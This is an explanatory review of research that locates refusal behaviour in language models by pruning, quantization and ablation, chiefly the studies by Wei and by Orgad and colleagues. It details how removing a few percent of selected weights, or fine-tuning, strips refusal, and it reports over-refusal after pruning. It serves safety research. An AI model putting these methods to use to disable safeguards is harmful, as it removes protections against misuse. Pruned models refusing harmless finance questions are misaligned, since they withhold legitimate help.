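# Locating safety behaviour in language models by compression and ablation

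## What does it mean to locate a behaviour by removing parts of a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests and answer questions honestly. They choose the examples and the training procedure but not where in the network the refusal behaviour ends up, and nobody can read its location directly from the billions of numbers that make up the network. Some researchers therefore damage the network by setting a few of these numbers to zero or storing all of them less precisely, then check whether the model still refuses, tells the truth and can do ordinary work. Neurologists have reasoned about brain injuries in this way since the nineteenth century, and much of the vocabulary, such as "lesions" and "dissociations", comes from them.

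A behaviour is *localized* if removing a small identifiable part of the model abolishes it while other abilities survive, and *distributed* if no small part has that effect. The difference matters in practice. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people check these copies for capability but assume refusal is intact. If refusal depends on a few parts, careless compression might destroy it, and anyone who wants to remove it has a small target. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, suggested that this dependence on a few parts may be why a little further training undoes refusal so easily. But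 a small part is also easier to inspect and monitor than a whole network.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers have damaged in this way. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their output to the token's current vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

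$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The final vector is the starting vector plus a sum of contributions from the model's layers, so an experimenter can remove one contribution and see what the rest produce. Removing one also changes the contributions after it, because later layers work on the output of earlier layers.

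An attention module consists of several heads working side by side, which mostly move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are added constants and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A *weight* is a single number in one of the matrices. A *neuron* is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, a hidden unit with thousands of weights feeding it. The literature is careless about this. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses "neuron" for the hidden unit, but Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight, so when they write of removing 3% of neurons they mean 3% of weights. Nor is a neuron a tidy unit of meaning. As Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated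 concepts, and removing it will then disturb all of them.

### Pruning, quantization and ablation

*Pruning* sets chosen weights to zero. If $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix $W$, the pruned matrix is $M \odot W$, which multiplies each weight by the entry of $M$ in the same position.

*Quantization* keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few values (sixteen at 4 bits). This changes nearly every weight slightly. Kaya writes the rounding error as $E = Q(W) - W$, where $Q(W)$ is the rounded version of the weight matrix $W$, so the compressed model runs on $W + E$.

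*Ablation* means removing a part's contribution to a model and measuring what changes. The part may be a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. Pruning a few weights to see what they do is a kind of ablation. For a head or a neuron, experimenters usually leave the weights alone and replace the part's output with zero or with its average over other inputs. The replacement value matters because zero may be a value that the rest of the network does not normally receive, and the resulting harm may have little to do with the part's normal function.

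Pruning and quantization can be used to locate a behaviour, but engineers also use them to save memory. Their usual rules for what to drop or round ignore refusal, so this kind of compression is called untargeted. It can still hurt refusal. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format and found nine in which refusal fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. But when compression changes every weight, a fall in refusal shows that refusal is sensitive to that particular damage and does not show which weights were responsible.

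Targeted removal starts from a hypothesis about particular parts of a model. Wei and colleagues scored each weight by its estimated effect on a set of refusals to harmful requests and, separately, on a set of replies to ordinary instructions. They then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary replies. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied a similar method to the production of harmful text. Because the experimenters know exactly which weights they removed, a change in behaviour is evidence about those weights.

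### From damage to location

Observing a model is easier than removing parts of it, but it gives only correlations. An attention head can carry information about harm that the model hardly uses when it refuses. Wei and colleagues found that, for more than half of the attention heads in Llama2-7B-chat, the head's output alone could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet for the same loss of general ability, removing the best-scoring heads weakened refusal less than removing weights chosen by their estimated effect.

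Interference tests whether a part is *necessary*: take it away and see if the behaviour goes. A part is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour on its own. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests refused, and $S$ a set of parts:

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model without } S)}{M(\text{intact model})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ active})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

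Removal experiments mostly test whether a part of a model is necessary for a behaviour. Orgad and colleagues state that the weights they identified are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses. This is expected, since any reply, harmful or not, also needs grammar and an understanding of the request. Claims of necessity also have a limit, which is known from neurology. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that if damage to X impairs Y, the damage is enough to cause the impairment, but it doesn't follow that every impairment of Y requires damage to X. Similarly, removing some other set of weights might abolish refusal just as well.

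The scores in the table below are invented. Sets A, B and C contain a thousand weights each and set D contains a million. The three columns on harmful requests add up to 100.

| Weights removed | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmful requests carried out (%) | Incoherent replies to them (%) | Honest answers (%) | Utility: ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
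| Set A | 9 | 88 | 3 | 79 | 69 |
| Set B | 94 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 69 |
| Set C | 7 | 11 | 82 | 21 | 34 |
| Random thousand | 95 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Set D | 58 | 39 | 3 | 74 | 67 |
| Random million | 60 | 37 | 3 | 74 | 67 |

Removing set A gives the result expected if refusal is localized. Refusal collapses, for a necessity score of 0.91, and the model carries out the requests in fluent text. Honesty and utility barely change, and removing a random thousand weights has no effect. This is a *single dissociation*, because the damage impairs refusal and spares honesty. The same result could occur if refusal were simply easier to damage than honesty. Removing set B is evidence against that explanation, because it impairs honesty and spares refusal. The two results together are a *double dissociation*, the pattern neurologists saw when some patients lost fluent speech but still understood it, while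 others spoke fluently but understood little. A double dissociation is good evidence that the two behaviours depend on partly different weights, but it does not prove that they have separate modules. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a simulated network that produces apparent double dissociations with a single mechanism.

Set C has a necessity score of 0.93, higher than set A's, but we learn almost nothing from it about where refusal is, because the model stops refusing only when it can no longer do much of anything. Wei and colleagues found a real example. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, refusal disappeared, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Every refusal score therefore needs a utility measure beside it.

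Someone who measured only utility alongside refusal would wrongly conclude that refusal is located in set D. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on all the behaviours tested. For set D that is 37 points out of 46, or 0.80, which looks high next to set C's 0.48. But removing a million random weights has the same effect, so the experiment shows only that refusal falls when a million weights are removed, whichever they are.

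*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies this control to general language ability in a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. Removing one type of attention matrix from the first thirteen layers cut the average reply length from 27.4 to 2.9, while removing equally many weights at random left it at 27.3. Removing a set of MLP weights about 27 times larger cut the average to 1.0, while removing as many at random raised it to 36.3, an effect that only the comparison reveals.

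A random set with the same number of weights may still be too weak a control, because removing a thousand weights near zero affects the model less than removing a thousand large ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore matched the magnitude of the weights as well, and they also tried removing the weights ranked just below the original set. Quantization leaves no untouched weights from which to draw a random set, so Kaya uses a *matched perturbation*, which changes the weights by as much as the rounding did but in a different pattern, for instance by shuffling the rounding errors among neighbouring weights.

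A table like this one cannot establish that refusal is distributed. Researchers would have to remove many small sets of components, one set at a time, and find that no removal abolishes refusal. Even that would be weaker evidence than finding a set whose removal does abolish it, because researchers may not have tried the right set, or the remaining components may have compensated for the loss.

### Scoring refusal, over-refusal and utility

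All of the above depends on being able to count refusals. The easiest way is to use a keyword list. *INSEP* (2026) searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 stock phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Wei and colleagues counted a harmful request as successful whenever the reply lacked phrases of this kind. The share of requests that succeed is the *compliance rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate.

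Keyword lists are fast and reproducible, but they only match wording. They count a disclaimer followed by everything the user asked for as a refusal, and a vague reply with no apology and no content as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) handles such cases with written rulings that count the first as compliance and the second as refusal. Keyword lists are useless in some experiments. Kaya, for example, forces the model to begin with the opening words of a compliant answer, and those words fill the part of the text that a keyword list would search.

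The usual alternative to phrase matching is a judge, a second model that reads the request and the full reply and assigns a label. Some judges are small classifiers trained for the job, and others are general chat models given instructions. Researchers check both methods against human labels, though people also disagree, mostly over replies that partly comply. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier matched the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. Kadadekar uses both a judge and a keyword list, and flags any model for which the two methods give refusal rates that differ by 20 points or more.

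Most of this matters for any study of refusal, but incoherent output matters especially for studies that damage the model. A keyword list scores a string of repeated syllables as compliance because it contains no apology, and set C in the table would then show a compliance rate of 93%, higher than set A's 91%. Scoring the string as a refusal would instead make the damaged model look safe. Kaya's judge therefore assigns one of four labels (complying, partly complying, not complying, incoherent), and *INSEP* uses separate yes-or-no questions for whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts an answer. A utility benchmark cannot replace this check, because the incoherence may appear only on harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights behind harmful text left benchmark scores largely intact, but when they also removed the pruned model's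 ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with degenerate text.

A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero on harmful requests, which is the best possible score, so careful studies also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A common test is XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. Kaya adds 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Over-refusal may need a different scoring tool, because a polite refusal contains no unsafe content for a classifier to detect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures compliance with a classifier that looks for unsafe content but goes back to phrase matching for over-refusal, where the classifier usually gave figures that were too low for the fine-tuned models.

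Utility is the least standardized of these measures. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks of reading and common-sense reasoning. Kaya measured how much probability each compressed model assigns to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Orgad and colleagues used a much wider set of tests, including mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction following. They found the largest loss in instruction following, which Wei's six benchmarks do not test.

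## Can the weights behind refusal be removed without harming other abilities?

Engineers had used pruning mainly to shrink models before Wei and colleagues used it to locate refusal. They wanted to find the smallest set of weights necessary for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They studied the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, a family of models from Meta that anyone could download and alter. Meta had trained these models extensively to refuse harmful requests.

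The team searched for the refusal weights using two sets of examples. The first pairs 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, with refusals that the 7B model had written. They kept another 100 AdvBench instructions for testing. The second set covers ordinary tasks and contains instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, with anything related to safety removed. They then scored every weight twice, once on a sample of 128 refusals and once on 128 ordinary answers.

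### Scoring weights and ranks

The main score, SNIP, comes from a 2019 method for pruning networks. It estimates how much the probability of a response would change if a single weight became zero. For a prompt and response $x$, the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$ is small when the model gives the response a high probability. The score of weight $W_{ij}$ on a dataset $D$ is

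$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight's distance from zero gives a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. Absolute values are taken before averaging, because otherwise the effects of a weight that helps one refusal and hurts another could cancel out. A high score therefore shows that a weight matters for refusals, but doesn't show whether it makes them more or less likely.

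SNIP also estimates the effect of removing each weight separately. Three percent of a 7B model is about 200 million weights, and the sum of their individual estimates poorly predicts the effect of removing them all at once. Researchers can use the scores to choose candidate weights, but they need to remove those weights to get evidence of what they do.

Wanda is a simpler score that needs no gradient:

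$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the list of values that reach the weight over all the tokens of the responses. Setting the weight to zero subtracts $W_{ij}$ times each of those values from one output of the matrix, and the Wanda score is the exact size of that change. But the score measures only the effect on the matrix's output, and a weight can change that output a great deal without affecting whether the model refuses. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so Wei and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

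Their third method, ActSVD, looks for directions instead of single weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which writes along one direction of the output. Wei and colleagues loosely call these pieces "ranks", and a matrix in the 7B model has up to 4,096 of them. ActSVD collects a matrix's outputs $WX$ on the refusals and uses a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ output directions that account for as much of them as possible. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the matrix

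$$\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$$

is the best imitation of $W$ on those responses that uses only $r$ ranks. Removing one rank shifts nearly every weight in the matrix a little, so a small number of ranks is not the same thing as a small number of weights.

### Why the highest-scoring weights are the wrong ones to remove

Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores eliminates refusal but also cuts benchmark accuracy to about 0.35, whether SNIP or Wanda picks the weights. That is no better than random guessing, which would score 0.375 because three of the six benchmarks offer two possible answers and three offer four. Removing only the top rank does almost as much damage, leaving accuracy at 0.38.

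A refusal, like any other reply, needs grammar and an understanding of the request. A weight that supports grammar makes refusals more probable, so it gets a high refusal score, but it would also get a high score if it were tested on writing recipes.

### Subtracting what ordinary work needs

Wei and colleagues therefore spared the weights that also rank high for ordinary answers. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$ percent of weights by refusal score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$ percent by utility score, the set to remove is the *set difference*

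$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

Suppose that a matrix had only five weights, with these scores:

| Weight | Refusal score | Utility score | Top two for refusal | Top two for utility | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

Weight 1 has the highest refusal score, but it matters nearly as much for ordinary answers, so the method removes only weight 2. This result depends on the cut-offs. Taking the top three weights for refusal would also remove weight 3. Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs and reported the ones with the best trade-off between lost refusal and kept accuracy.

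The procedure ranks weights separately within each row of each matrix, so every row contributes the same share of candidates before the subtraction. The method can show that refusal is localized in the sense that it depends on a sparse set of weights, but it is badly suited to showing that those weights sit together in one layer or module.

For ranks, the equivalent of set difference is *orthogonal projection*. Let $\Pi^s$ be the projection onto the output directions that matter for refusals and $\Pi^u$ the projection onto those that matter for ordinary answers. The part to remove is

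$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

and the altered matrix is $W - \Delta W$. The formula takes the refusal part of the output and subtracts from it whatever lies along the utility directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the output is $(3, 1)$, utility depends on the first coordinate, and refusal depends on the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The refusal part of the output is $(2, 2)$. Removing its utility component leaves $(0, 2)$, and subtracting that from the original output gives $(3, -1)$. The utility coordinate is still 3, while the component along the refusal direction has halved. Some of the refusal component remains because the two directions overlap and the method preserves the overlap.

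### Results on Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues tested the altered models in three ways. The first test used plain requests with Meta's standard system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The other two tests were adversarial and omitted the system prompt. One added a suffix that an algorithm had optimized to defeat refusal. The other sampled five replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. The table shows the range over the five best settings of each kind on the 7B model.

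| Removed from the 7B model | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, adversarial suffix | Compliance, any of five replies | Accuracy (intact: 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of weights | 0.06–0.21 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.54–0.58 |
| 2–3% of weights | 0.70–0.92 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Under 2.5% of ranks | 0.65–0.71 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.59 |

Removing 3% of the weights raised compliance to almost 100% in the adversarial tests, but compliance was lower on plain requests. With 2–3% of its weights removed, the model still refused 8% to 30% of plain requests, and with under 1% removed it refused most of them. The usual summary, that compliance rises from zero to almost 100%, is also inaccurate about the adversarial starting point, because the intact 7B model already complied when some of the suffixes were added.

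Wei and colleagues also conclude that utility survives, counting accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable. That standard is lenient, since guessing scores 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.53 removes roughly a quarter to a third of the model's margin over guessing. Removing ranks hardly changes accuracy, so it gives clearer evidence that refusal can be separated from other abilities in this model, though the model still refuses about a third of plain requests. The separation was worse in the 13B model. Four of the five best rank removals kept accuracy at 0.60–0.62 but raised compliance on plain requests only to 0.30–0.41, while the fifth raised compliance to 0.91 but lowered accuracy to 0.52.

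Which weights are removed matters. One method removed up to 300 of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen by how well a probe (a simple classifier) could recognise harmful instructions from each head's output. This worked less well than set difference. The probe scores differed little between heads, with even the worst head reaching 78%. Removing a head also removes everything it does that is unrelated to harm.

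In a further check, removing the weights with the *lowest* refusal scores left the 7B model's accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly harder to attack, whereas removing a random 10% of weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusal. So the ranking is better than chance, at least on the 7B model. On the 13B model, the benefit was smaller with SNIP, and with Wanda the model became easier to attack. The main experiment compares set difference with other selection rules, but not with a random set of the same size.

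Refusal and utility also overlap more in some parts of the network than in others. Wei and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the five-weight example, the top two weights on each score make up three distinct weights, one of which is on both lists, so the index is 1/3. For the top 5% of weights on each score in the 7B model, the index was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. A comparison of the top 100 output directions showed the same pattern. Weights that serve refusal and little else are therefore easier to find in the MLPs, which may be another reason removing attention heads worked poorly.

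### Other models, judges and datasets

All of these results come from one old model family. Karamat and Chamon (2026) ran a replication on the same 7B model in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* They removed 2.95% of the weights and got a compliance rate of 91%, while accuracy on a different set of benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 47.1%.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, tested the SNIP and Wanda scores on newer models and included a random baseline. They added random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights instead of zeroing them, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compliance rose from 15.3% to 37.6% with weights ranked by SNIP and to 36.8% with Wanda. Adding noise to a random 1% of weights gave 15.6%. On Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model with a different design,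 compliance rose only from 3.2% to 9.8% with SNIP. Adding noise does less damage than removing weights, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2, but they show that the effect is not limited to one model family or to keyword scoring.

Qi and colleagues also built a score that replaces the loss with a judge model's estimate of how safe the reply is and scales the gradient by how widely the weights vary. Adding noise to the 1% of weights it ranked highest raised compliance to 59.1% on Llama-3-8B and 24.2% on Qwen3-30B. SNIP therefore does not find the most sensitive weights, and the size of a 3% set may depend as much on the score as on refusal.

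Keyword scoring is a weakness of the original study, though perhaps a modest one for an intact Llama-2 model. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, had a person label 100 of that model's replies to harmless requests that sound harmful. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Altered models are harder to score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared a list of refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies to harmful requests, many from models whose refusal they had damaged by fine-tuning. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and 92% of these contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by the classifier. One such reply, which a phrase list counts as compliance, only repeated a request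 for a program to steal company data and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". Some of the compliance that Wei and colleagues recorded may have been replies like this, or incoherent text from a model with accuracy near 0.5.

A more serious concern is that the method selects different weights when given different harmful requests. Li and colleagues ran it with ten sets of harmful requests on four models and measured the share of weights common to all ten selections. For SNIP, this overlap was 0.28–0.46 before they subtracted the utility weights and 0.15–0.26 afterwards. For Wanda, it was 0.55–0.72 before and 0.25–0.37 afterwards. When each set covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar content tended to give more similar weights.

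Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports a related failure for subspaces of the weights. But the overlap test is strict, because a weight counts as part of the common core only if every selection includes it. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share essentially none, so an overlap of 0.15 is far above chance. The results are consistent with a common core plus a large set of weights that varies with the examples. Testing whether removing only the core abolishes refusal would settle the matter, but Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and behaviour to later work.

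### Freezing the weights that refusal needs

Fine-tuning can undo refusal even when the training examples are harmless. If refusal is located in a certain set of weights, freezing those weights should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table gives the compliance rate on plain harmful requests afterwards.

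| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The percentages are shares of all the model's weights, taken from the top of the refusal ranking. Even the smallest frozen set is more than three times the size of the sets in the pruning experiment and should contain nearly all of their weights, but freezing it made no difference. With two thirds of the model frozen, training on 50 harmless examples still produced a compliance rate of 0.85.

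The pruning result shows that the model, as Meta trained it, needs these weights to refuse reliably, but not that keeping them is enough. Fine-tuning can stop the model from refusing even when the weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism, but they did not test this.

Later work makes the suggestion more plausible. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safe models on 100 harmless examples, and compliance with harmful requests then reached up to 85.7%. They applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer to see which words the model favoured at that point. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. Forcing the reply to begin with a refusal-style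 phrase cut compliance by 50% without changing the weights. Much of the refusal mechanism seems to have survived fine-tuning, with later computation overriding it. If so, freezing that mechanism would not help.

Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing whole layers preserves refusal when a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples. They first located the damage from fine-tuning by *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run into another. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the original model's state into the fine-tuned model restored refusal when done at layer 15 or later. They then repeated the training with the first 18 of the 32 layers frozen. After 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of requests, down from 92–96% before training. Restoring refusal now required patching at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to layers that the training could still change.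 Freezing the corresponding layers also failed in all five other models they tested.

The phrase list again overstates the harm somewhat. In the six models with frozen layers, the share of replies that the classifier rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of those replies carried a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing does protect refusal when there are few harmful training examples. With only five, the frozen Llama model still refused 91–96% of requests, while a model with the same number of layers frozen at the other end refused 16–24%. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. Li and colleagues point out that other groups reported that freezing preserves refusal, and this dependence on the training data helps explain the conflict. One of those groups froze a band of middle layers and tested it with ordinary instructions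 and backdoored data. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the same four models with harmful examples, refusal fell to between 0 and 19%, and freezing the chosen band worked no better than freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere.

The best evidence in favour of freezing comes from Qi and colleagues. They trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on their own measure, leaving the other 90% fixed, and used harmless data for classifying news, answering medical questions and solving arithmetic problems. On the news task, Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.8 points, compared with 10.4 points when they trained a random 10%. Both versions learned the task about equally well. Since the number of trained weights was the same, their location must matter for refusal. But they tested only harmless data, and someone who wants to remove refusal from a downloaded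 model can train whichever weights they like.

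## Does producing harmful answers depend on different weights from refusing?

Wei and colleagues searched for the weights responsible for refusal. Orgad and colleagues instead searched for the weights a model uses to write harmful answers, to find out whether removing them would leave it unable to write harmful text even after someone had disabled its refusals. Their main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 14 and 32 billion weights.

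### A score with a sign

Their method is called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. It uses the SNIP score without the absolute value:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2 on a harmful answer. Its score $I$ is −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, removing the weight would make the answer more likely. SNIP gives the weight the same score in both cases, but B-TAP removes it only in the first. Because B-TAP keeps the sign, a weight's opposing effects on different answers cancel out, so the method favours removing weights that help produce many of the harmful answers.

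The scores come from two sets of examples. For the pruning set, the team disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy answer 412 AdvBench requests, so the harmful text is the model's own. The preservation set contains 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. For this set, the team used the absolute value of each score, because a weight may matter for ordinary work whether its score is positive or negative. They then took the set difference, as Wei and colleagues had done.

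### How much harmful writing disappears?

An intact chat model refuses most harmful requests, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that it can't write them. Orgad and colleagues therefore bypassed refusal before testing. In their hardest test, they pruned the refusal weights and also used *prefilling*, which makes the reply start with a compliant opening. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or harmless text, to 1, for a specific and fully compliant answer. The requests came from a separate dataset, HEx-PHI, and covered five kinds of harm.

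The team removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model. In the hardest test, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, which is a necessity score of 0.48 by the formula of Barez and colleagues. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). Their intact versions scored about 0.65 under the same attack on AdvBench requests, which would put their necessity scores at roughly 0.8 and 0.3.

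On AdvBench, the reductions were much larger, between 82% and 95%, with a loss of at most five points of accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. But those figures are the best from a range of pruning levels, and the requests resemble those the team used to score the weights. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary, not sufficient, but even "necessary" seems too strong for Llama and the larger Qwen, which kept half or more of their harmfulness on HEx-PHI.

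Some of the largest reductions come from easier tests. Pruning cut the harmfulness score by more than 99% in all three models against a role-play prompt combined with translation into nine languages. But these models could still refuse, and pruning had made them more likely to do so. Pruning was less effective in Llama against prompts that open with many invented examples of compliance. With 256 examples, it lowered Llama's score from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the intact one.

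Pruning left ordinary abilities mostly intact. Llama and the 14B Qwen each lost about four points on TriviaQA and four or five on a group of reasoning tests. But the team found a large side effect, not detected by these benchmarks, when they asked the models harmless questions about personal finance. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but after pruning the 14B model began 73% of its replies with an apology, and the 32B model 46%. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and pruning seems to have extended this caution to related topics.

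### Are these weights specific to harm?

Because harmful answers differ a great deal in content, Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm depends on its own weights. They scored weights on one kind, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as privacy violations, having first removed any training request that involved both. Pruning for one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of nearly every other kind. The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped considerably, but they hardly overlapped with the weights that scored highest for answering trivia questions.

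Removing random weights of matching number and magnitude had almost no effect on harmfulness or utility. This is unsurprising for such a small set, since very few individual weights in a large model matter much on their own. Removing the next-ranked weights was a more demanding control. This also reduced harmfulness, though less than removing the top-ranked set did, and the difference grew in the harder tests. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful answers and weights that do not.

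B-TAP does not make every ability look separable. Using it to prune factual knowledge, scored on TriviaQA answers, reduced harmful writing roughly in step with trivia accuracy. This result also fits the idea that harmful answers draw on general knowledge, which pruning the harmful-answer weights leaves mostly in place.

Weights can appear to support only one behaviour because nobody tested the right related ability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used B-TAP to remove 1,000 weights that support *sycophancy*, here meaning adopting a user's false claim. The models deferred to users less, and their benchmark scores barely changed. But they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source supplied the right one. When the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights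 were the same.

### Writing, refusing, recognizing and explaining harm

Orgad and colleagues next compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing, recognizing that a request is harmful, and explaining why. The table shows the effects of removing the weights for the first two. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and the explanation score from 1 to 5.

| Model and weights removed | Harmfulness | Refusal rate (%) | Explanation | Harmful requests recognized (%) | Harmless requests called harmful (%) |
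|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 0.55 | 85 | 4.6 | 99 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful-answer weights | 0.04 | 99 | 4.2 | 100 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal weights | 0.73 | 6 | 3.0 | 99 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 0.17 | 100 | 5.0 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful-answer weights | 0.00 | 100 | 3.9 | 90 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusal weights | 0.78 | 4 | 3.7 | 63 | 0 |

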